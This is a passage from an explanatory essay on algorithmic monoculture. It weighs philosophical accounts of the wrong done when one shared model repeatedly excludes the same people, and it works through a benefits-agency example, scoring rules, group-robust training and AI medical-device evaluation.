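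Behm could complain both that one algorithm shut him out everywhere and that it did so because of a disability. To test whether the first complaint can stand alone, suppose the algorithm had instead marked him down for wearing brown shoelaces. Creel and Hellman think he would still have a serious complaint about being shut out everywhere, but not one against any single employer for using a silly rule.

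### Why one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

An applicant who calls a rejection arbitrary could mean that no rule governed it, but that is hard to say of an algorithm, which is a rule. He could mean that he couldn't have predicted it, but employers don't generally owe applicants predictability. Creel and Hellman think he most plausibly means that the employer chose a method that, on the evidence, served the employer's aims badly. That complaint assumes the employer owes it to him to pursue its own interests efficiently, and they see no reason to believe in such a duty.

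They give the same answer to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Suppose Jane and Joe are equally good at making widgets, but a program picks only Jane. They are alike only in relation to the employer's purpose of finding good widget makers, so Joe's complaint is again that the employer could have served that purpose better.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. An employer may owe applicants the criteria it advertised, a criminal court owes defendants accuracy, and rejecting people for their race wrongs them even when it is efficient. Their argument covers fields such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria are laid down. Benefits law does set criteria, and the agency owes every entitled claimant her money, so even one refusal wrongs her. The question for a job applicant is whether repetition can turn a permissible rejection into a wrong, but the claimant has already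 been wronged, so the question for her is whether repetition adds anything to that wrong.

### What changes when everyone uses the same rule

Creel and Hellman's argument about repetition has four steps:

1. An employer that rejects a qualified applicant for an arbitrary reason usually does not wrong him.
2. If the same rule operates across a whole sector, it costs him a large share of his opportunities.
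3. Shutting a person out of so much requires a justification.
4. An arbitrary rule has no justification, because it doesn't even serve the employers who use it.

Nothing in these steps refers to a group, so the complaint can hold even when every measure of group fairness looks good. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply to the same 20 employers, and a shared program rejects 50 of each. An auditor would find a 5% error rate for both sexes at every employer, and would find the same rates if the employers used 20 unrelated programs that each rejected 50 men and 50 women at random. But the shared program leaves 100 qualified people without an interview anywhere, while the unrelated programs would almost certainly leave nobody in that position.

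Creel and Hellman only briefly defend the claim that wide exclusion needs a justification. They point out that many moral theories would support it, because wide exclusion can stunt people's abilities, limit their freedom, keep them among the worst off or place them at the bottom of a social hierarchy.

These theories differ on whether repeated failure is a distinct wrong or only a greater harm. If one shared program rejects Juan at 20 firms, and 20 unrelated programs happen to reject another man, both end up without work. Their complaints are equally strong if they depend on how badly off the men are. But if the objection is to one program having so much power over a person's life, only Juan can make it. Creel and Hellman's phrase "a monopoly of opportunity" suggests they have this power in mind.

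It is harder to say who wronged Juan. According to Creel and Hellman, no single employer did, and no employer controls what its rivals buy. The vendor that supplies them all and the state that permits this are better candidates. Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a sector. A benefits agency doesn't have the employers' excuse, because it makes all the decisions itself.

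### Can accuracy justify the exclusion?

The benefits model is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. It makes fewer mistakes than the officers, and a mistake about one person doesn't make a good method arbitrary. Creel and Hellman say that even a rational tool may lack sufficient justification when it shuts people out on a large scale, because it may only help a company meet its own aims. The agency has a better justification, since the model's accuracy gets more entitled people paid.

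But the need for accuracy doesn't justify using the same model every time. If one program identifies Juan as a good candidate and misses Alice, and another does the reverse, an employer has no reason to prefer either. Such differences can affect many people. Creel and Hellman cite a comparison of the three US credit bureaus in which 29% of consumers had a gap of at least 50 points between their highest and lowest scores. If every lender relied on one bureau, some of those people could be refused loans everywhere, even though another bureau's equally defensible score would have got them one.

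The complaint is stronger the more the person loses. Creel and Hellman consider exclusion less serious when only one or two employers use the tool, or when the exclusion affects a less important part of life. In the pymetrics simulation, every applicant could get a recommendation from some of the models, so even the least successful were heavily burdened but not shut out of a whole sector.

Applicants may have a separate complaint that employers misled them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that someone who applies to two employers may reasonably expect two chances. If the employers share a model, the first score determines the second. Employers could answer this complaint by telling applicants about the shared model, but disclosure wouldn't help someone whom the model rejects everywhere, and repeated rejection can lead people to stop looking for work.

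### Too narrow a way through

A fair contest can still leave people with too few ways to succeed. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues make this point in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) with a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, only warriors enjoy wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Warriors' children usually win because they get better food and training. Suppose the society corrects this by sending every child to a warrior academy from birth. Children now have an equal start, but a child who would have made a fine scribe still has no route to a good life, and neither does a gifted fighter whose talents the contest misses.

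The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such a contest a *bottleneck*, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Its *severity* depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it bars those who fail. Its *legitimacy* depends on how well its purpose justifies it. Jain and colleagues adopt Fishkin's view that a severe bottleneck can warrant action even if it is legitimate. Unlike Creel and Hellman's argument, this one applies equally to accurate and inaccurate models.

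It doesn't count against every shared model, though. Jain and colleagues imagine a society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They think this society offers the kind of pluralism that matters, because many different people get repeated chances at things they value. A dozen different algorithms that all favoured the same few people would not offer it, since variety among models is useful only if it leads to different people succeeding.

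For a claimant with no other income, the benefits agency is a severe bottleneck, because a refusal denies her the money she needs for everything else. This is true whether officers or a model decide. But a second officer might approve her claim, whereas the model will refuse it again unless her circumstances change.

Bottleneck theory helps a regulator decide where to act first. It is less useful for explaining what anyone owes a particular person who fails to get through a bottleneck, because it is a way of assessing the whole structure of opportunities.

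### What could an excluded person reject?

Contractualism starts from individual complaints. In the abstract for an MIT talk, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) asks whether it is unfair to let an algorithm's quirks consistently exclude a small number of people. According to Hedden and Raghavan's summary of her unpublished manuscript, she argues that people whom a shared model excludes everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion without simply moving it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its choices.

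The condition about moving the exclusion matters because replacing the program that misses Juan with the one that misses Alice would only give Alice the same complaint. If the decisions vary instead, and the number of jobs is fixed, someone else must still go without whenever Juan is hired, but it need not be the same person each time. Someone who loses one job this way has a weaker complaint than someone who can never get one.

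Frick's argument about vaccines compared the risks that people face from a policy. Creel's version concerns the effect of a whole system of decisions on a person, so a series of rejections can be objectionable even if each one is acceptable. It is also less demanding than a strict ex ante view, because it applies only when the alternative would impose a small burden. Bringing back the benefits officers would not meet that condition, since it would mean 4,000 more wrongful refusals. Having an officer review the claims the model refuses might meet it.

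Human review would help only if people make mistakes that differ from the model's and from one another's. Creel's abstract describes human mistakes as typically varied. That description fits the asylum judges better than the two dermatologists, whose errors overlapped more than the two models' errors did.

### A claim to a chance

Critics of shared models also draw on John Broome's theory of fairness. A person has a *claim* to a good if others owe it to her, perhaps because of her need or merit. Fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, which can't be divided, Broome would hold a lottery. The loser at least gets a chance, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim. If a doctor simply chose the other patient, her claim would not be satisfied even in this way.

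Broome extends this to unequal claims. He finds it implausible that equal claims should get equal chances but a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. He proposes a *weighted lottery*, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. Two claims with strengths of 51 and 49 would get chances of 51% and 49%.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) use this theory against shared models in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They object to what they call the systemic denial of claims, in which one decision-maker after another passes over the same person. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to ten firms that can each interview 25. If the firms share a ranking, the same 75 people miss out at all ten, but if each firm draws lots separately, only about six do.

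They also argue that models can only estimate the strength of a person's claim. In one widely used census dataset, 95% of people have recorded characteristics that match those of at least one high earner and at least one low earner. A model given only those characteristics can't tell the two apart. Always choosing the person with the top score treats a rough estimate as certain, so the same person may lose every time.

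Weighted lotteries have their own problems. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines two patients who need the same medicine, one to stay alive and the other to save a finger. Broome's weighted lottery might give it to the patient with the injured finger. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond with a partial lottery, which leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can work out how strong each claim is, an objection Sharadin (2016) discusses in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. Jain, Creel and Wilson answer that any method of sharing out scarce goods involves similar estimates.

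### Are middling chances fairer?

Hedden and Raghavan reject using Broome's theory to object to shared models. They point out that job candidates rarely have equal claims, since some are better qualified. Broome says only that he finds a weighted lottery plausible when claims are unequal, and they think fairness may instead require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

One might object that the same people would then win every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that claims based on need change, because a person who has just received something usually needs it less. But receiving something can strengthen a claim based on merit. A first job provides experience that makes a person a stronger candidate for the next one, so someone wrongly rejected early on may be a weaker candidate later.

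Their other reply accepts Broome's theory. Suppose two candidates compete for one job, and their fair chances are 90% for the stronger and 10% for the weaker. A shared model certain to choose the stronger candidate gives them 100% and 0%, each ten points from the fair chance. A system that gives them 50% each is 40 points away. Giving everyone some chance can therefore be less fair than giving someone none. Hedden and Raghavan compare this with soup kitchens, which might not exist in a perfectly just society but which nobody should close in ours.

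The reply works less well when the model is wrong. If the model is certain to choose the weaker candidate, each person's chance is 90 points from the fair one. A model that ranks four out of five pairs correctly would still leave people only 26 points from their fair chances on average, which is better than tossing a coin. But that is an average, and a strong candidate whom the model ranks last is further from her fair chance than a coin toss would leave her. If the model keeps making the same mistake about her, this happens every time she applies.

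### When the claims could all be met

Jain, Creel and Wilson recommend lotteries only for some decisions. They think randomising verdicts would be unfair, because a criminal court must judge each defendant on the facts, not against other defendants. They count welfare benefits among the scarce goods, but that description fits a programme with limited places better than one that owes money to all 100,000 claimants.

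Broome's theory can't fully explain what is wrong with refusing an entitled claimant. *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises that his kind of fairness means treating equal claims equally, which is perfectly achieved even if everyone gets nothing. An agency that refused all 100,000 claims would be fair in this sense but would wrong every claimant.

The theory does help to explain why the group that the model serves badly has an additional complaint. Its members have the same claim to the money as everyone else, but they face a 60% risk of refusal instead of about 3%. The officers, who put everyone at a 10% risk, are fairer in this respect. But Broome doesn't think fairness always decides the matter. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five because the greater good outweighs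 the unfairness. Broome could likewise call the model unfair and still recommend it, if avoiding 4,000 wrongful refusals were a large enough good.

### Does it matter who is left out?

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues that the harms of monoculture are not just a form of discrimination. An example from Creel and Hellman shows why. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data happened to be bad employees. The model might learn to reject everyone who went there. Williams is a prestigious American college, so its graduates are hardly a disadvantaged group, but they would have a serious complaint if every employer used the model.

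The people a model fails may not share a simple trait, such as having attended the same college. Creel and Hellman worry about an "algorithmic Job", a single person whom models persistently misjudge, like the blameless man in the Bible who suffers one disaster after another. Some computer scientists reply that nobody can demand fairness for every possible group, since any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong. Creel and Hellman accept this for a single round of decisions but not for repeated ones, because an auditor can identify one applicant, say Juan, after his first rejection and check whether the next ten employers reject him too.

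A shared trait can make the wrong worse, however. Jain and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that what Deborah Hellman calls *compounding injustice* occurs when a decision-maker treats an earlier wrong, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim still worse off. Their example is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate their future needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs and directed extra care away from them.

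Two versions of the benefits model show what this adds. Each refuses 60% of a group of 5,000. In one, the group consists of disabled people whom officers used to refuse wrongly, and the model has learned to count past refusals against applicants. In the other, the members have in common only that the same faulty scanner copied their forms. Models do learn from such accidents. One system for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to use the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner stamped on its images, as a sign of the disease, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned on the way to hospital.

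Both groups lose the same amount of money, and both can complain of unequal treatment. But the agency is also using its past injustice to the disabled claimants as a reason to refuse them again.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson raises a different concern, which he calls *patterned inequality*. Decisions that favour people who are already likely to succeed tend to reproduce existing differences between visible social groups and the stereotypes about them. His objection applies even if there was no earlier wrong and the decisions treat no individual unfairly. If the model keeps refusing disabled people, others may come to see disabled claimants in general as dishonest, including the 2,000 whom it pays. People whose forms went through the same scanner won't be stereotyped in this way, because they aren't a visible social group.

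A trait such as race, age or disability therefore matters because of its history and social meaning. Racial disadvantage often involves both past injustice and lasting stereotypes. A disability may be nobody's fault, but a disabled person's employment gap may exist because employers refused to adapt their workplaces. Most people grow old, so over whole lifetimes a penalty for age is shared more equally than a penalty for race. It can still do serious harm to someone who loses a job at 58 and has few working years left to recover.

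Even people with no shared trait can suffer compounding injustice. Juan's rejections leave a gap in his work record, and other employers' models may then reject him for the gap. By Creel and Hellman's account, the first arbitrary rejection did not wrong him, so there is no injustice to compound until the rejections have shut him out of much of the job market. Injustice can compound sooner for a claimant who is entitled to benefits, because the first refusal already wronged her. If the model counts that refusal against her when she next applies, it compounds the injustice whether or not she belongs to a disadvantaged group.

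## How should an evaluation count errors that fall together?

An agency might accept that a refusal is worse when it compounds an earlier injustice, or when the same model has refused the same person before. Somebody still has to choose between the officers and the model, and evaluations usually compare systems by a single number. Any rule for calculating that number implies a view about concentrated errors, even if nobody has discussed it.

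### Four scoring rules

Let *r* be a claimant's risk of wrongful refusal. With the officers, *r* is 0.1 for everyone. With the model, *r* is 0.6 for the group of 5,000 and about 0.0316 for the other 95,000. A lower score is better under each of these rules.

| Rule | Formula | Officers | Model | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | Average of *r* over all claimants | 10% | 6% | Model |
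| Worst-group error | Highest average *r* in any group | 10% | 60% | Officers |
| Weighted error | Errors outside the group + *w* × errors inside it | 9,500 + 500*w* | 3,000 + 3,000*w* | Model if *w* is below 2.6 |
| Powered risk | Sum of *r*ᵏ over all claimants | 100,000 × 0.1ᵏ | 5,000 × 0.6ᵏ + 95,000 × 0.0316ᵏ | Model if *k* is below about 1.58 |

Total error treats all refusals alike, whoever they fall on.

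*Worst-group error* is the error rate of the group that a system serves worst. Choosing the system with the lowest worst-group error ignores errors outside that group. This rule would reject even the improved model that makes 1,050 mistakes instead of the officers' 10,000, because that model wrongly refuses 21% of the group. The rule can also lead to many more errors elsewhere in exchange for slightly fewer in the group. Suppose one new model wrongly refuses 10% of the group and 3% of other claimants, while another wrongly refuses 9% of everyone. The rule favors the second model, which wrongly refuses 50 fewer members of the group but 5,700 more people outside it.

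Weighted error lies between these extremes. The two systems tie when 9,500 + 500*w* = 3,000 + 3,000*w*, so *w* = 2.6 and each scores 10,800. Anyone who would keep the officers on this basis must think that sparing one group member matters more than sparing 2.6 other people.

Powered risk needs no special weight for a named group, because it is calculated from each person's risk. When *k* is 1, it gives the same ranking as total error. When *k* is 1.58, the officers and the model both score about 2,630. When *k* is 2, the officers score 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000. The model scores 5,000 × 0.36 = 1,800 for the group and about 95 for everyone else, so it does nearly twice as badly. As *k* rises further, the highest risks dominate the sum, and the ranking approaches that of worst-group error.

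An agency should choose its rule and weights before it sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the answer can adjust the weights until the answer changes.

### Do chances have diminishing value?

Stefánsson holds that a gain in survival chance matters more when the chance is low, just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to its owner than a fourth. His view offers a moral basis for giving extra weight to people at high risk.

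To illustrate, he takes the square root of each person's chance and adds up the results. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Safety measures that raise the chances of 100 other miners from 80% to 81% produce a total gain of about 0.56, so the rescue is better. With 180 other miners, the safety measures would be better. The square root therefore provides a rule for when the numbers are large enough to outweigh the rescue, which Frick's account lacks.

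The same calculation works for the chance of being paid, except that a higher score is now better. The officers score 100,000 × √0.9, or about 94,868. The model scores higher, at 5,000 × √0.4 + 95,000 × √0.968, or about 96,650. The model still scores higher with a logarithm, which penalises low chances much more heavily, at about −7,630 compared with −10,536 for the officers.

The square root and powered risk both give priority to people with poor chances, but powered risk counts against the model at a power of only 1.58. The results differ because the priority grows at different rates as chances fall. With the square root, an extra percentage point is worth 1.5 times as much to someone with a 40% chance of payment as to someone with a 90% chance. With squared risks, it is worth six times as much. The square root's weights are heaviest for people with almost no chance, and the group's 40%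 is well above that.

Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues for the weaker principle that, if two people are otherwise alike, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one more likely to die. That principle alone isn't enough to choose between the officers and the model, because it doesn't specify how much better this is.

How an agency describes its claimants can also reverse the answer. Stefánsson means objective chances, which don't depend on what any official knows. Suppose the model's victims are doomed once they submit their claims, as on Steuwer's view. Then 94,000 claimants have a chance of 1 and 6,000 have a chance of 0, so the model scores 94,000, below the officers' 94,868. If the model instead made the same number of errors at random, it would score about 96,954. The square root therefore gives the agency a reason to spend money on scattering the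 errors, even if this prevents none of them.

Eyal uses another wartime example to question that kind of spending. During an air raid on a crowded British city, a streetlamp left on by mistake makes one house a target. Turning it off would be costly and would only cause the bombs to hit another house. Stefánsson's proposal implies there is a moral reason to turn it off anyway. He accepts this implication, though he admits that some readers will find it hard to do so.

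He is less sure how far the proposal extends beyond survival. He thinks it plausibly covers severe illness and paralysis, but he allows chances of income to count in the ordinary way, without priority for people whose chances are low. A benefit that keeps someone housed and fed may be closer to survival than one that supplements a comfortable income.

### Counting how people end up

The legal scholar Matthew Adler also gives priority to the badly off, but he applies that priority to the lives people end up with, not to their chances. He is a *welfarist*, meaning he judges policies only by their effects on people's wellbeing.

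Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, explains the difference with two people, Lillian and Maya. Suppose we can either toss a coin that will leave one of them with a wellbeing of 70 and the other with 30, or give each of them 49 for certain. The coin toss gives each of them an expected wellbeing of 50, which is better than 49, but one of them will certainly end up with 30. If we add the square roots of their wellbeing, which gives priority to the worse off, the coin toss scores √70 + √30, or about 13.84, and the safe option scores 7 + 7 = 14.

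Adler would choose the safe option, for much the same reason Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve gave in the case of the two boys' eyesight. He shows that no rule giving priority to the worse off can always match the choices of a fully informed decision-maker and always follow everyone's expected interests. He thinks such a rule should drop the second requirement.

*Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), an earlier article he co-wrote, applies this approach to identified victims. US regulators often limit the risk to any one person as well as the total number of deaths. Suppose one waste dump exposes each of 1,000 townspeople to a one-in-1,000 risk of death, while another exposes each of 100,000 city residents to a one-in-50,000 risk. The city dump will cause two deaths on average and the town dump only one, but each townsperson faces 50 times the risk that each city resident does. An identified victim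 is the extreme case, in which one person's risk is close to 100%.

The article argues against giving these individual risks a weight of their own. For each way a policy could turn out, we could change who dies without changing how many. If the same person died in every case, a statistical victim would become an identified one. But the number of deaths in each case would be the same, and so would the inequality that people actually experience. The article concludes that policymakers should focus on "the prospects for equity, not on the equity of prospects".

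The article also describes how a planner who cares about equal prospects could waste nearly everything she has to give. A coin toss decides which of two people gets 100 units of wellbeing. Once the coin lands, their prospects are unequal, and she can give up one unit to toss again. If she uses one plausible formula for the value of equality, she keeps doing this until only two units remain. Stefánsson's answer to this kind of example is that a fair draw settles people's competing claims, so its result gives nobody a reason to hold another draw.

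On Adler's approach, the claimants' odds do not affect the result in the benefits example. If all claimants are otherwise equally well off, every refusal counts the same, and the model's 6,000 refusals are better than the officers' 10,000. The group gets extra weight only if its members are worse off to begin with.

Suppose losing the benefit lowers everyone's wellbeing by 15 units, from 64 to 49 for people outside the group and from 16 to 1 for group members. If we measure the harm of a refusal by the drop in the square root of wellbeing, it is 8 − 7 = 1 for an outsider and 4 − 1 = 3 for a group member. Errors on the group therefore count three times as much, which is above the break-even weight of 2.6, and the officers do better than the model, with a weighted error total of 11,000 against 12,000. If group members instead fell from 25 to 10, errors on them would count about 1.8 times as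 much, and the model would do better.

Adler's approach makes part of the dispute easier to investigate, because an agency can find out how claimants live with and without the money. It would give extra weight to disabled people with no other income, but none to people whose only misfortune was that a faulty scanner copied their forms. Anyone who agrees with Broome that unequal chances are unfair in themselves will think Adler has left out that unfairness.

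In *Risk Equity*, the economist Kip Viscusi rejects equal risk as a goal for a different reason. He proposes that governments spend the same amount per life saved in every area, which would save more lives overall. A benefits agency could apply this to the cost of correcting an error. If each review cost $50, and three in five refusals were wrong in the group but only one in ten elsewhere, correcting an error would cost about $83 in the group and $500 elsewhere. Reviewers should then start with the group, even if its errors carry no extra weight.

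### Equal risks can mean more victims at once

Errors can also fall together by happening at the same time. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with a wish to avoid many deaths at once.

| Risks to the two people | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% and 30%, independent | 21% | 58% | 21% |
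| 50% and 50%, independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The chance that both people die is the product of their risks. If the two risks must add up to 100%, that product is largest when they are equal. Making the risks more equal therefore raises the chance that both die and the chance that neither does. Keeney shows that anyone who scores outcomes only by the number of deaths, and prefers equal risks, must also prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a certain number with the same average. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters prefers the certain number.

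Drawing lots to decide which of the two dies would avoid the conflict in this case, because each would face a 50% risk and they couldn't both die. But a rule based only on the number of deaths can't distinguish this lottery from the certain death of a named person, since exactly one person dies either way. To address both concerns, an evaluation has to measure individual risks separately from the number of victims.

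*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) gave people a similar choice between the certain death of one person in a population, not yet identified, and a separate small risk to everyone that added up to one expected death. Most showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain death.

For the benefits officers, the conflict hardly matters. If they make 100,000 independent decisions, the number of errors will be within about 190 of 10,000 roughly 95% of the time. The danger is much greater when one fault affects everyone. For example, a model might make no mistakes unless a software update fails, which has a 6% chance and would make it refuse every claim. Each claimant has the same 6% risk. On all four scoring rules, this model does at least as well as the one in the main example, provided the group's errors count at least as much as other people's. Yet there is a 6% chance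 that 100,000 people will lose their money at once. An evaluation that reports only average risks, even separately for each group, will not show this danger.

### Which groups, and how many test cases?

Whoever chooses the groups can determine which system has the lower worst-group error. If the group of 5,000 contains as many men as women, and so do the other claimants, the model's error rate is 6% for both sexes, and it does better than the officers in an evaluation by sex. If all 5,000 belong to an ethnic minority of 25,000, as in the earlier example of a misleading audit, the model's error rate for the minority is about 14.5%, and the officers do better in an evaluation by ethnicity. If the agency gives extra weight to errors on the whole minority rather than only the 5,000, the break-even weight rises from 2.6 to about 4.5.

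Testing for legally protected characteristics is an obvious place to start, but it won't reveal errors that fall on people who recently moved house. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, with about 98 claimants in each on average. Seventeen define more than 131,000 groups, which is more than the number of claimants.

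An agency can't avoid choosing groups by comparing error rates for individuals instead. Each claimant gets one decision, which is either right or wrong, so the 5,000 worst-served individuals have an error rate of 100% under both systems. If people face several decisions, an evaluation can also report the systemic failure ratio, which doesn't require choosing groups.

Small samples cause further trouble. A standard formula for the margin of error around an observed rate *p* from *n* cases is:

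1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a 60% error rate measured on 50 test cases, this gives about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. That is enough to show that the model treats the group worse than the officers do, but not to settle how much extra weight the group's errors would need. If the rest of the example stays the same, the break-even weight is about 3.6 for a true rate of 46% and 2.0 for a true rate of 74%.

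A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 50 from the group. To reduce the margin of error to five points, the agency would need about 370 claims from the group. It could get them by sampling about 7,400 claims at random or by deliberately selecting more from the group, which it can do only if it already suspects a problem.

Testing many small groups also creates false alarms. Suppose an agency tests 100 separate groups with 50 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 6% in all of them. There is about a 95% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 14% or more. The model would then look worse than the officers on worst-group error, even though it is better for every group. The agency should retest any apparent worst group on new cases before relying on the result.

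### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also account for small groups during training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has little influence. *Worst-group training*, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, is designed to reduce the highest error rate among a list of groups. In each round, the program measures the model's error in every group, gives more weight to examples from the group that currently has the highest error, and adjusts the model.

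Suppose this produced a benefits model that refused 20% of the group and 5.5% of everyone else. It would make 6,225 errors, slightly more than the original model's 6,000, so a developer who looked only at total error would discard it. But it would lower the group's risk by 40 points. An evaluator would prefer the officers to this model only if they gave each of the group's errors more than 8.5 times the weight of anyone else's.

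The method can fail when a large model memorises its training examples, because the error measured on those examples then falls to almost nothing in every group, even if the model still makes mistakes about new people. Developers therefore have to restrain the training and check the results on cases the model has not seen. Extra weight also can't supply the information needed for a correct decision if a group's forms lack it.

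A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often claimants are entitled, so that about 70% of the claimants it gives a 70% chance of being entitled are entitled. Scores can be right on average but too low for one group and too high for another. *Multicalibration* requires scores to be approximately right within every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as disabled people and people over 60.

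An algorithm can achieve this by searching for a group and a score level where the scores don't match the outcomes. It moves those scores to the observed rate, then searches again. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. The list of groups can be very long, but the algorithm can check only groups defined by recorded information.

Even correct scores can lead to concentrated errors. Suppose 60% of one group's claims are valid, but nothing on the forms shows which ones. A calibrated model will give each of these claims a score of 60%. If the agency pays only claims that score at least 70%, it will refuse all of the group's claims, including the valid ones.

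Both methods are well established in machine-learning research, but they deal only with technical questions. Somebody still has to choose the groups and the pass mark, and decide how many errors to accept elsewhere in order to help the worst-served group.

### What medical evaluations report

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much a large evaluation can reveal about different groups, and how soon those groups become too small to assess. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and marked suspicious areas for them.

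Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. Gommers and colleagues also broke down the detection rate by age, breast density and type of cancer. The improvement was consistent across ages and densities, but it appeared only for invasive cancers and not for *in-situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

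The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). They tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. Even with data on race and ethnicity, they would have had difficulty assessing a small group. The women screened with AI had only 420 cancers, and screening found 338 of them. A group making up 5% of these women would have had about 21 cancers at a typical cancer rate. With 21 cases, a detection rate of 80% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

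Each woman had only one kind of screening, so the trial also can't show how often two radiologists would have found a cancer that screening with AI missed. Results improved on average, but some women screened with AI may have had cancers that only the two radiologists would have caught.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on the evidence that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices should submit. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups.

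Taken literally, that test is stricter than total error but less strict than worst-group error. Every group must gain, but the groups need not do equally well. The benefits model would fail because it raises one group's risk from 10% to 60%. The version that refuses 9% of everybody would pass, and so would one that refused 9% of that group and 1% of everyone else.

The FDA's draft is not binding and is labeled "Not for Implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include guidance on AI. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices with generative AI before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

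Monitoring matters because an update can change which patients a model fails. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that, under final but non-binding guidance from August 2025, manufacturers can describe planned changes to an AI device in advance. They may then be able to make those changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. A plan that checked only average performance could allow an update that helped most patients but harmed a small group.

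Some products never reach this stage. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness devices and on software that supports clinical decisions. The revisions allow companies to sell more products without prior FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins*. A hospital that wants to know how well such a product works for its own patients may have to ask the manufacturer or run the tests itself.

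## What changes when the failures can be foreseen?

Suppose the benefits agency tests the model before the switch and learns that it would wrongly refuse 60% of a group of 5,000 claimants. The agency then has options besides keeping the officers or replacing them all. It could send those 5,000 people to officers and use the model for everyone else, which would leave only 3,500 errors and expose nobody to more than a 10% risk of error.

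Under this split, the officers would decide only a twentieth of the claims they handle now. It does at least as well as both original systems on all four scoring rules. An agency that knows about the group therefore can't defend using the model for everyone just by pointing to the officers' 10,000 mistakes.

Alternatively, officers could review every claim the model refuses. That would take 6,000 human decisions and, if the officers judged independently, leave only 600 people wrongly refused. This option looks better in the example than it would in practice, because everyone in the example is entitled and overturning a refusal is always right. In a real agency, officers would also overturn some correct refusals. They might also defer to the model. If they upheld half of its refusals without thinking and judged the rest for themselves, 3,300 people would remain wrongly refused, and the group's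 risk would still be 33%. Hiding the model's answer from the officers would help. But even a perfect review takes time, and 60% of the group would have to wait for one, compared with about 3% of other claimants.

### When sending people to an officer fails

The agency may be unable to tell who belongs to the group. If it could find only half of the members, the total would be 4,750 errors, and the 2,500 people it missed would still face a 60% risk. Sending more people to officers would catch more members, but every 1,000 people outside the group sent by mistake would receive about 68 more wrongful refusals than under the model. Some people will not want to tell a benefits office about a disability, and treating claimants differently because of a protected characteristic can raise legal problems. The agency could instead let anyone ask for an officer, but the people who most need one may not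 know that they do.

Officers may also be bad at these cases. If they wrongly refused 40% of the group, the split would leave 5,000 errors, and at 60% it would not reduce errors at all. The two dermatologists in the earlier comparison, like the AI models, were least accurate on dark skin. An officer who sees only claims the computer has referred might come to treat the referral as a warning sign.

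### Letting the model pass on doubtful cases

Many developers avoid having to identify a group by letting the model *abstain*, or pass a case to a person, when its confidence is below a threshold. This works well if most of the model's mistakes are among its least confident answers. But a model that has learned a misleading rule can be confidently wrong. It might treat a gap in someone's work record as strong evidence against the claim, even though gaps in this group are usually caused by illness.

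Suppose the model passes 10,000 claims to the officers, 1,000 of them from the group. If it is confidently wrong about most of the group members it refuses, the results might look like this.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims passed to officers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Model's error rate if it decides every claim | 60% | 3.2% |
| Model's error rate on the claims it keeps | 70% | 1.2% |
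| Final errors, including the officers' | 2,900 (58%) | 1,900 (2%) |

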